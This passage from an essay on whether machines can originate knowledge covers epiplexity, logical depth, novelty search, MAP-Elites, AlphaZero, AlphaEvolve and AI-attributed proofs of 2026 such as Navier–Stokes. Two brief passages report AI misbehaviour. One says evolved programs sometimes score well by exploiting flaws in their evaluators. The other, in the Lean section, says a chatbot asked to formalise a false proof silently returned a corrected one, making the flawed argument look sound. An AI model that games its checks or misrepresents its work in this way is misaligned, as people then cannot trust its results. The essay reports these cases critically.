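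The Kolmogorov bound implies that training added hardly any information. Training uses random numbers, but a short seed can generate those, so the rules, the training procedure and the seed together determine every weight. Anyone with all three and enough computers could produce the same network. But someone without a computer couldn't use them to play like AlphaZero, just as someone without time to divide couldn't name the factors of 8,023. Finzi and colleagues conclude that the computation itself produced the information.

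They compare AlphaZero with perfect play. The minimax search that Shannon described for chess would find the best move in every position if it could run to the end of the game. It is a short program, so for a player with unlimited time the best strategy contains very little information. Nobody has that much time, so AlphaZero uses a large network in place of the small program, much as knowledge of gliders replaced rule 54.

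This explanation of how the knowledge could come from so little seems right to me, but it doesn't show how much knowledge there is.

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how much information it contains. Finzi and colleagues warn that the space needed to store each weight separately can greatly overstate that information, and they don't measure it for AlphaZero.

Finzi and colleagues did measure epiplexity on a large collection of human chess games. They trained some networks on the moves of each game followed by the final position, and others on the final position followed by the moves. Predicting the moves from the final position is harder, and the data in that order had more entropy and more epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, the networks given the position first were about as good as the others at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was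 ahead. So the extra structure was useful beyond the original task, though the researchers stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee this.

### Logical depth

The physicist Charles Bennett had earlier proposed measuring the work behind an object instead of the length of its description. An object's logical depth is roughly the time that its shortest or nearly shortest programs take to produce it. As Bennett explains in *Complexity in the Universe*, a string of zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A string of coin tosses is shallow too, because its shortest program just copies it out, which is also quick. The second million digits of pi may be deep, because every known short program takes a long time to calculate them, but nobody has proved that no faster one exists. A fossil is deep because it is plausible only as the product of a long evolution. An old rock may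 be shallow if a computer could quickly simulate its uneventful history.

Bennett proved that a fast deterministic process can't turn shallow objects into deep ones, but a slow one can. He calls this a slow growth law. A program can therefore give out depth that nobody put in, provided it runs for long enough. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), he also calls one object deep relative to another if every nearly shortest program that computes the first from the second is slow. Large prime factors are deep relative to their product if there is no fast way to find them. AlphaZero's weights are probably deep relative to the rules of chess, but they would be shallow if there were an undiscovered shortcut for computing them.

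Running time isn't the same as structure, however. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, object that depth is very hard to estimate and that even short, fast programs can behave in complicated ways. Running Rule 54 for 48 steps on 64 cells, for example, takes only 3,072 cell updates, so its output is shallow, yet it contained a lot for the networks to learn. Epiplexity captures this structure because it depends on the observer's time limit. Depth is better for showing that something took a long computation to make, regardless of the observer.

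### Revealed or originated?

A defender of Lovelace can accept all of this and say that the machine only revealed what the rules already implied. On this view, AlphaZero's openings followed from the rules of chess before anyone built a computer. Epiplexity partly supports this view, because it depends on what the observer lacks. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, notes that the epiplexity of simulated data can collapse if the learner also receives the simulator's code. The new information then looks like a measure of our ignorance, which the machine has reduced.

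As with part of Delacroix's defence, this would count against mathematicians too, since the axioms already imply every theorem they prove. By its own wording, Medawar's law applies equally to acts of mind and computer operations. If revealing a consequence of the rules doesn't count as originating anything, Euclid didn't originate his proof that there are infinitely many primes. If his proof does count, the defender needs some other reason to deny that the machine can originate anything.

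Besides working out consequences, mathematicians invent definitions, choose axioms and decide which questions are worth asking. A machine that only works out consequences does none of these other things, so it is fair to distinguish it from a mathematician. But that distinction is about what a particular machine does, and no theorem about information shows that a program couldn't do the other things too.

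Selection matters at least as much. A very short program could print every proof from a set of axioms in order of length, and given unlimited time it would prove every theorem that follows from them. Its whole output has a lower Kolmogorov complexity than many of the single theorems in it, because picking one out takes extra information. Few people would call this program a mathematician, since someone would still have to find the rare results worth keeping among the trivial ones.

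## How can a search find what its designers did not know?

A program that prints every possible proof leaves its readers to find the good ones, while a search program does some of the selecting itself. In the simplest kind, called generate and test, one part produces candidates and another, the evaluator, scores them and selects which to keep. The designer needs a way to recognise a good result but doesn't need to be able to produce one.

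In 1952 W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who worked on cybernetics, asked whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. Shannon had already thought that it might. A machine could do so just by applying its designer's method faster, but it is harder to see how it could find a better method than its designer knew. Ashby's answer was random variation plus selection, in which the machine makes random changes to the way it plays, keeps those that win more games and drops the rest. The designer has to supply the rules and a way of telling a win from a loss, but does not need to know the better method.

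A search of this kind can be completely deterministic, because its variation can come from numbers generated from a short seed instead of a truly random source. It needs varied candidates and an evaluator that can distinguish between them.

The speed of a search depends heavily on how much information its evaluator gives. Suppose a lock has 20 switches and opens for only one of the $2^{20}$ settings, about a million. If the only test is whether the lock opens, a program has to try about half a million settings on average. If the test also shows how many switches are right, the program can flip one at a time and undo any flip that lowers the count, so it needs at most 21 tests. The lock's maker already knew the combination and learns nothing new from the search. Chess is different because a program's designers can specify what counts as a win without knowing how to achieve one.

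### Searching for novelty

An evolutionary algorithm is a generate-and-test program that keeps a population of candidates. It scores them, copies the best with small random changes called mutations, and repeats this for many generations. The score usually measures closeness to a goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011) argued in *Abandoning Objectives* that such a score can lead a search into a dead end, because the steps towards a solution don't always look like progress. Their example is a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart, so you first have to push them together to get out. They call a problem deceptive if a search that follows the score is unlikely to reach the goal in a reasonable time.

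Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. The designer chooses a way to describe each candidate's behaviour as a point in some space, and a measure of distance between points. The novelty of a candidate $x$ is its mean distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

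Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbour, taken from the current population and an archive of earlier candidates that were highly novel when they appeared. The archive helps stop the search from returning to areas it has already explored.

Lehman and Stanley tried novelty search on a simulated two-legged robot. Early candidates fall over. Scoring them on distance favours whichever falls furthest, which probably doesn't lead to walking, while novelty search favours any that fall in a new way. Once candidates have fallen in a few different ways, a later one has to stay up for a while to do anything new. The robots from novelty search walked significantly further than those selected for distance.

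In their simpler maze experiment, a simulated robot has a fixed time to get from a starting point in a maze to a goal. Six sensors measure the distance to the nearest obstacle in different directions, four more give the rough direction of the goal, and a small neural network turns the readings into steering and speed. The search is for a network that can drive the robot through the maze, not for a route.

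One version of the search scored each network by how close to the goal its robot finished. The hard maze has dead ends that lead towards the goal, and the real route first leads away from it. A network whose robot drives into a dead end therefore outscores one whose robot has started along the real route, and the first network's descendants take over the population.

The other version scored novelty. It treated a robot's final position as its behaviour and averaged the squared distances to its $k$ nearest neighbours. If $k$ is 3, a robot that finishes 1, 2 and 2 units from its nearest neighbours scores $(1+4+4)/3 = 3$, while one that finishes in an empty corridor, 10, 20 and 20 units from its neighbours, scores 300. Once the dead end is full of robots, another robot that finishes there scores almost nothing. A robot that gets a little way down an unexplored corridor scores well even if it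 finishes further from the goal.

Lehman and Stanley also ran a version that assigned scores at random. A run succeeded if a robot finished within five units of the goal.

| Runs that solved the maze | Medium maze | Hard maze | Hard maze with two outer walls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Random scores | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | not tested |

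A later passage in the same paper gives four successes, not three, for closeness in the hard maze. In that maze, scoring robots by closeness to the goal worked no better than giving them random scores. Even in the medium maze, scoring by closeness took about three times as many trials as scoring by novelty. The last column shows a weakness of novelty search. With two walls gone, robots could drive into the empty space outside and finish somewhere new every time without learning anything about the maze.

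The main result held up in later runs by other researchers. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports that novelty search solved the medium maze in 49 of 50 runs and the hard maze in 48. It solved one harder maze in 39 of 50 runs and another in 24.

*Agent Spaces* (2021) objects that novelty search depends on a subjective choice, because someone has to decide by hand what counts as behaviour for each problem. Lehman and Stanley agree that the measure must fit the problem, and they tested how much the choice mattered in the hard maze. Recording the robot's position 200 times during a run instead of once made no significant difference. They also divided the maze into squares and treated all robots that finished in the same square as identical. Even with only four squares, the search solved the maze consistently. But when they described behaviour only by distance from the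 goal, the search succeeded in just 11 of 40 runs, because robots in different parts of the maze counted as the same. A crude description could work as long as it didn't lump together places that were far apart.

### Keeping the best of each kind

A designer usually wants candidates that are good as well as different. Quality-diversity search looks for many kinds of solution and the best example of each. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes MAP-Elites, a simple and widely used method.

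The user chooses a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and a few features of interest, such as height and weight. Ten bands of height and ten of weight make a grid of 100 cells. The program generates some random designs and puts each in the cell that matches its height and weight. It then picks a filled cell at random, mutates the design in it, and measures the result. If the matching cell for the new design is empty or holds a slower design, the program puts the new design there. Otherwise, it discards the new design.

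A tall, heavy robot thus competes only with other tall, heavy robots. A slow design can survive if it is the fastest of its kind, and one of its descendants may later be the fastest light robot. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches did, though they describe their own results as preliminary.

*Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) questions whether deceptive problems require special effort to preserve diversity. Its method divides the maze into regions and treats the reward a robot collects in each as a separate objective. To choose a parent, it goes through the objectives in random order, each time keeping only the remaining candidates that do best. With 16 or 64 objectives, this did better in the maze than MAP-Elites. Combining everything into one number may therefore cause more of the trouble than having objectives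 does. But dividing the maze into regions also relies on a designer's judgement that location matters.

### Learning from games against itself

A maze has a fixed goal, but a game strategy can be judged only by its results against an opponent. In self-play, a program plays against itself, so its opponent is always about equally strong. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists what people built into AlphaZero. They gave it the rules of the game, matched the network's inputs and outputs to the grid of the board, set the amount of random exploration according to the typical number of legal moves, and counted chess games that went on too long as draws. They also designed the learning procedure, but supplied no openings or piece values.

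Training repeats these steps:

1. The network takes a position and produces two things: a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$, and a forecast $v$ of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Its weights are random at first, so the output is meaningless.
2. Before each move, the program explores 800 continuations. It favours moves with a high probability, a good forecast and few visits so far. The share of visits that each move receives is $\pi_a$.
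3. The program picks a move at random in proportion to these shares. It plays both sides this way until the game ends, and the rules give the actual result $z$.
4. The training procedure adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the error $l$, and the next games use the new weights.

The error is

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term corrects the forecasts. If the network forecast 0.8 and the player lost, the term is $(-1-0.8)^2 = 3.24$, but a forecast of −0.5 would have given 0.25. The second term corrects the move probabilities. If the network gave a move a 10% probability and the search spent 70% of its visits on it, training raises that probability. The last term discourages large weights.

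This works because the search usually chooses better moves than the network does alone. The network may rate a sacrifice poorly, but if the search follows it to checkmate, the rules determine the result exactly and no forecast is needed. Training teaches the network some of what the search found, so the next search starts with a better network. The search also averages the forecasts for many positions, so errors tend to cancel out. Silver and colleagues point out that minimax can carry the largest error through to the final choice.

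Samuel's checkers program also learned by playing itself, but he had to give it a list of features that might matter. AlphaZero's network developed its own features. After 44 million training games, it had rediscovered the twelve most common human chess openings, which were new to the program.

DeepMind (2017) claimed that AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that learned Go in this way, was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The claim is fair about its strategy, which nobody taught it. But self-play corrects only errors that show up in the program's own games and searches, so a mistake that neither copy exploits can persist.

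### Language models as a source of variation

Many problems in mathematics resemble chess in that a proposed answer is easy to check but hard to find. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) tackles one of them. The task is to fill a grid with as many ones as possible while avoiding certain patterns. In the simplest version, no four ones may form the corners of a rectangle. The best possible result for a three-by-three grid is six ones:

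$$\begin{matrix}1&1&0\\1&0&1\\0&1&1\end{matrix}$$

Changing any zero to a one completes a rectangle. The best number is unknown for many larger grids, but a short program can check any particular grid quickly.

A search could mutate the grids directly or mutate programs that construct them. A program can capture a general pattern in a few lines, but a random change to its text nearly always breaks it. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a system that replaces random mutation with a language model. The model was trained on a great deal of existing code, so its changes tend to make sense. An evaluator then runs and scores each program the model generates.

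Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) extended the idea from single short functions to programs spread over many files. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person first writes the instructions, a starting program and the evaluator. The system then picks earlier programs from an archive and puts them in a prompt, and the language model generates edits. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes each edit as a passage to find in the old program and the text to replace it with. The system applies the edits, runs the new program, records its score and adds the program to the archive, where it may be picked for a later prompt.

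AlphaEvolve can keep its archive varied by dividing it into separate populations, called islands, or by using a MAP-Elites grid based on features such as program length. Without that variety, the search might settle early on small variations of one good program.

Language models often produce confident false statements. These do little harm here because, as *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) points out, the actual result of running the program replaces anyone's opinion of it. Model output that calls a new version of the program faster doesn't affect its score. However, this protection is only as good as the evaluator.

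The search can also have two levels. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes one arrangement in which the language model writes a program that itself searches for good constructions. The evaluator runs this program for a fixed time and scores the best construction it finds. Each call to a language model takes a lot of computation, so it makes sense for the call to produce a program that can then test a huge number of candidates with little computation.

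AlphaEvolve doesn't change the weights of its language model. The model is a fixed program, but its proposals can still improve because the archive gives it better material to work from. Some systems also change the weights. TTT-Discover, for example, adapts its model to the particular problem during the search.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites at least seven related systems from 2025 and 2026, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, AdaEvolve and EvoX. The method doesn't require a company's private model. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that achieved competitive results on one set of design problems using a single model with public weights.

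Other successors try to improve the ideas that go into the search. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) found that a shortage of good ideas can hold back the search in scientific fields, so its system, DeepEvolve, does research before it writes code. *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026) observes that only the text in the prompt steers AlphaEvolve's proposals, and describes systems that retrieve geographical knowledge to guide their proposals. Unlike AlphaZero, these systems draw on an enormous amount of human writing, so people contribute much more to what the systems find.

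### When does a search count as open-ended?

A search may go on running long after it has stopped producing anything interesting. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, proposed a definition of open-endedness that depends on an observer. The observer watches a system's products appear one after another and tries to predict later ones. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the error in predicting product number $T$ after seeing the first $t$. The system is open-ended for this observer if its products are both novel and learnable:

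$$\text{Novel: for all } t \text{ and } T>t \text{ there is a } T'>T \text{ with } \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

$$\text{Learnable: for all } t<t'<T,\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

The first condition is that, whenever the observer stops learning, an even less predictable product is still to come. The second is that seeing more of the earlier products always helps the observer predict later ones. A television showing random noise fails the first condition, because once the observer has learned that every shade is equally likely, later pictures are no harder to predict on average than earlier ones.

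Hughes and colleagues give AlphaGo as one example of an open-ended system. Its products are the successive versions of the player that training produces, and the observer is a strong human player. Later versions are novel because they win with moves that professionals would think unlikely. They are learnable because people who study AlphaGo's play do better against it.

Taken literally, though, the definition implies that AlphaGo can't stay open-ended for ever. Its network has a fixed number of weights, each stored with limited precision, so only finitely many versions are possible. Leaving randomness aside, an observer who stops learning at some point can make only finitely many different sizes of error in predicting them. Once the version that produces the largest error has appeared, no later version can produce a larger one. Hughes and colleagues allow for such cases by calling a system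 open-ended up to some time limit. They put the limit at about a month of training for AdA, an agent that learned from 25 billion possible tasks in a simulated world.

They judged that, by the same definition, a language model trained on a fixed set of data was not open-ended for anyone able to model that data. They thought this might change if something outside the model tested its output. AlphaEvolve's evaluator does this, but only for problems where someone can write an evaluator.

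### Why searches run out

A closed deterministic machine with $n$ bits of memory has at most $2^n$ possible states, so it must return to an earlier state within $2^n$ steps. Because each state determines the next, the machine then repeats the same sequence forever. The row of 64 cells on which researchers ran rule 54 has about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible states. At a billion steps a second, it would have to repeat a state within 600 years.

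This is rarely a practical limit. One kilobyte of memory already allows about $10^{2466}$ states, and the proof no longer applies if the machine receives outside data or more memory. Artificial evolution has usually stalled much sooner, for other reasons. Lehman and Stanley describe Tierra, a system from the early 1990s in which self-copying programs competed for resources on a simulated computer. Parasites evolved, followed by programs immune to them, but Tierra and similar systems eventually produced little that was new. In PolyWorld, simulated creatures began to flock and forage without being programmed to, and then innovation seemed to slow too. Another system, Geb, passed a formal test of open-endedness but didn't approach the diversity of nature.

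Many researchers concluded that these worlds were too simple. Hughes and colleagues make a similar argument about POET, which evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that cross them. They expect POET to plateau once its agents can cross every terrain it can represent.

Any search has this kind of limit, because it can find only what its candidates can express. Samuel's program could adjust the weight of each feature on his list, but it couldn't give weight to a feature that wasn't on it. AlphaEvolve largely avoids the problem because its candidates are programs, which can express any procedure a computer can carry out. But there are so many possible programs that the search depends heavily on which ones the language model tends to generate.

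The evaluator also limits a search, because the search keeps whatever scores well, whether or not the designer would have wanted it. Evolved programs have sometimes scored well by exploiting flaws in the rules.

### Are these choices just orders?

A defender of Lovelace could say that the designer's choices are the orders. People chose checkmate as the aim of chess and the robot's final position as its behaviour, and the machine did what they knew how to order it to do. Samuel said much the same about aims. People also do some of the searching between runs. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* tried six values of $k$ in each maze and used the one that worked best. If a search succeeds only after its designers have adjusted it many times, they deserve some of the credit.

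But designers can specify a test, as they can a procedure, without specifying the result. The program that checks grids for rectangles doesn't contain a better grid. When Lehman and Stanley divided their maze into four squares, their description of behaviour could distinguish only four outcomes, which is far too little information to specify a network that can drive a robot through the maze.

A machine can also set some of its own tests, as POET does when it generates new obstacle courses. People still wrote the rule for generating them. However many levels of rules a designer adds, people will have chosen the top one. That alone doesn't make the results theirs, just as a pupil's ideas don't all belong to the teacher.

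The defender has a better case where nobody can write an adequate test of the results. A program can count the ones in a grid, but no one has a reliable formula for the quality of a novel. A search for good novels therefore still needs people, or a model trained on their judgements, to decide what to keep.

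## What have AI systems discovered that nobody knew?

To show that a machine's result is new to history in Boden's sense, someone has to check that it is correct and then look for earlier versions, which may be in an obscure journal or somebody's unpublished drafts. Even if the result is new, the machine's share of the credit depends on who chose the problem, who supplied the ideas, and how many failures people threw away before announcing a success.

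### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, and won four. Lee won the other after playing a move that AlphaGo had rated very unlikely. At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players call this a shoulder hit, and professionals rarely played it so far from the edge because it lets the opponent build secure territory along the edge. Commentators wondered whether it was a mistake, and Lee thought for more than ten minutes before he replied. Fan Hui, the European champion, who had lost to AlphaGo the previous autumn, said it was "not a human move" and came to find it beautiful.

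Before AlphaGo played against itself, it trained on games between strong human players to learn to predict their moves. It estimated the chance of a person playing move 37 at about one in ten thousand, but chose the move after searching through what might follow.

That figure doesn't prove that nobody had ever played such a move, because strong players have made many millions of moves. It also doesn't show that the move was good. The opinion of professionals and AlphaGo's win are decent evidence that it was, but not proof. Lee later said that he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that merely calculated probabilities, and that this move persuaded him it was creative.

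People chose the game and built AlphaGo, which ran on 48 of Google's specialised chips during the match. Nobody picked move 37 from a list of suggestions, but people singled it out afterwards from the hundreds of moves the program played that week.

### Records that anyone can check

A short program can check most of AlphaEvolve's results, whereas nobody can prove that move 37 was the best move available. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that it had tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. The system matched the best known result in about 75% of them, improved on it in about 20%, and fell short in the rest.

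One improvement was in multiplying matrices, which are square grids of numbers. The schoolbook method for two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications of numbers, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found one that takes seven. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method twice takes $7 \times 7 = 49$ multiplications instead of the usual 64. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and allows complex numbers.

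Shmuel Winograd published a method in 1968 that multiplies 4×4 matrices with only 48 multiplications. It assumes that $ab = ba$ for all the entries, which is true of numbers but not of the blocks of a larger matrix, so it doesn't work when applied repeatedly to larger matrices, as Strassen's does. AlphaEvolve's result is new because its method uses 48 multiplications without this assumption. For large $n \times n$ matrices, the number of multiplications grows roughly as $n^{2.792}$ with AlphaEvolve's method, compared with $n^{2.807}$ with Strassen's. It grows even more slowly with other known methods, but they are impractical at any realistic size.

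Another record was for the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is 6 for circles in the plane and 12 for spheres in ordinary space. In eleven dimensions it is unknown, and the best known arrangement had 592 spheres until AlphaEvolve found one with 593. To check it, a computer only has to confirm that none of the 175,528 pairs of spheres overlap.

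*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, by Terence Tao, another mathematician and two DeepMind researchers, reports a larger trial of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It again matched the best known result in most of them and improved on it in several. Sometimes it worked on a few sizes of a problem and found a formula that covered every size. But it found no counterexamples to several famous conjectures that the team tried, perhaps because the conjectures are true.

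In both trials, people chose the problems and wrote the evaluators. They chose problems with a score that a search could raise, so these success rates are weak evidence of how the systems would do in mathematics in general. Some of the old records had probably received little attention, which would have made them easier to beat.

### How many problems did the machines try?

A success is less impressive if it took many failed attempts, but companies often announce only their successes. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. That summer it published solutions to ten more problems. It said that nobody had made progress on the main result of any of them for at least a decade, and that each solution had cost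 less than $2,000. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on and failed to solve. If only one attempt in 20 had worked, each success would have cost up to $40,000, including the failed attempts.

In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger batch of new results from an unreleased model, with 722 manuscripts grouped into 372 families. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. That is about nine families for every hundred problems, though a family needn't correspond to a single problem. The average result took as much computing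 as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open question about how well fast algorithms can approximate the answers to hard problems. Another contains a claimed solution to the free group factor problem, which dates from the 1940s.

Some of the proofs are also written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that this was true of about 42% of the main results, so more than half had only a written proof. On 7 October, the day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. The errors affected only a small part of the collection, but specialists had hardly begun to read the rest.

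OpenAI had consulted a panel of mathematicians, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence. The group said that the batch included solutions to hundreds of open questions, but it hasn't endorsed the findings. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, the group had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing behind such results. OpenAI published estimates of the computing. According to Dent's (2026) *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, it also said that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. But it didn't publish the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much help they contained.

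### Navier–Stokes

The same model had already produced the most important result that anyone has attributed to an AI system. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid that can't be compressed, they are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = \nu\,\Delta u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity at each point, $p$ its pressure, $\nu$ its viscosity and $f$ any outside force, such as stirring. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as it moves along. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could determine whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can blow up, meaning that its speed becomes infinite within a finite time.

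Clay's official statement lists four results, any of which would win the prize. Versions A and B require a proof that flows without an outside force stay smooth forever. Versions C and D require a proof that a flow can break down, and they allow an outside force as long as it is smooth.

You could easily produce a blowup if any force were allowed, by writing down a flow whose speed becomes infinite and choosing the force $f$ to balance the equation. But that force would normally become infinite too. The hard part is finding a flow whose enormous terms cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced such a flow on 8 September and claimed versions C and D of the problem. The flow starts from rest and becomes a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up while its total energy stays finite.

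OpenAI started the project on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had resolved two Millennium problems. Its staff gave all the open Millennium problems to groups of agents, which are copies of the model that can use tools and send each other messages. They gave versions A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem to different groups than versions C and D. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours solving a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. The staff then moved agents from other problems and gave them the Euler solution to build on.

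The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once. They reached a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and check a version in Lean. The Navier–Stokes effort generated about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

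People also guided the work as it progressed. They encouraged groups to try different approaches, then used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to gather the most useful insights and pass them on. OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compared this to a bumble bee "cross-pollinating across different groups" (The New York Times, *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*).

The underlying strategy came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They built flows from an infinite series of layers, each well behaved by itself, that together blow up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but the combined force was too rough for Clay's rules, and the remaining step was to make it smooth. Quanta Magazine reports that Charles Fefferman, who wrote Clay's statement of the problem, considers these two the heroes of the story.

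Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released their own AI-assisted results based on the same strategy. They found a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. Buckmaster alleged, Scientific American reported, that OpenAI had heard of the pair's progress and adopted their method. The pair had also kept drafts in Codex.

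In its announcement, OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of this work, and acknowledged that the pair had priority on the forced Euler problem. It said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. According to the Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, OpenAI also said an internal investigation had found that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system, even through training. This denial is stronger, but it relies on the company's own investigation.

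### What a Lean check covers

A Lean check shows that the code proves the exact statement at the top of the file. People still have to confirm that this statement is the one they care about. The check also doesn't show that the written proof published with the code is correct.

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show that a chatbot can correct a false proof while translating it into Lean. Their example is the claim that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$, which is true because the expression equals $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that used $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead, which is $-1$ when $x$ is 0, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors. Anyone who saw only that Lean accepted the code might conclude that the original argument was sound.

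Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. In one lemma, the paper controls a function using four extra derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean version of a bound contains a quantity that the paper's version doesn't, and is proved by a different argument. They conclude that the Lean code doesn't verify the written proof, but they don't claim that the proof is wrong.

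The theorem looks more reliable than the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs. Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Its prize rules require at least two years in print and general acceptance among mathematicians. OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

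Later results have widened the gap between checking a proof and understanding it. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. This is the first half of another Millennium problem; the second half, whether the theory rules out massless particles, remains open. Five outside physicists checked that about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* notes that they didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten thinks that ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the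 1990s.

On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, again working with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, a formula whose zeros determine how far the count of prime numbers differs from its expected value. It states that all the zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, have a real part of exactly one-half. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts had claimed the much weaker result that none has a real part above 7/8. If Alpöge's proof is right, it superseded that result about six weeks later.

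Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* describes how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. Alpöge chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced me", he wrote, and supplied key steps that he was not yet expert in. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean.

The same article says that nobody outside the team had reported confirming that the code states the right problem. But the Hindustan Times article on the two problems quotes a joint certificate, dated 21 November, from the organisation that develops Lean and the one that supports its mathematical library. They examined both the statement and the proof and certified them as correct. The certificate seems more reliable because it names the bodies responsible and specifies what they checked.

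Alpöge and Buckmaster also posted a 79-page paper on 20 November claiming a Navier–Stokes blowup with no outside force. That would be more striking than OpenAI's result, because the fluid would break down entirely through its own motion. One step depends on a numerical data file they hadn't yet released, so nobody else could fully check it.

### Whose discoveries are they?

AlphaEvolve's records are the clearest case of something new to history, because the old records were public and anyone with a computer can confirm the new ones. Move 37 is probably new too, although its value rests on expert judgement and nobody can search every game people have ever played.

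The Navier–Stokes theorem also seems to be new. When OpenAI announced it, Buckmaster and Alpöge had a checked proof for Euler and an unverified one for an easier version of Navier–Stokes, but not the full result. So OpenAI's agents could have gotten a head start from Buckmaster's drafts, but not the finished theorem.

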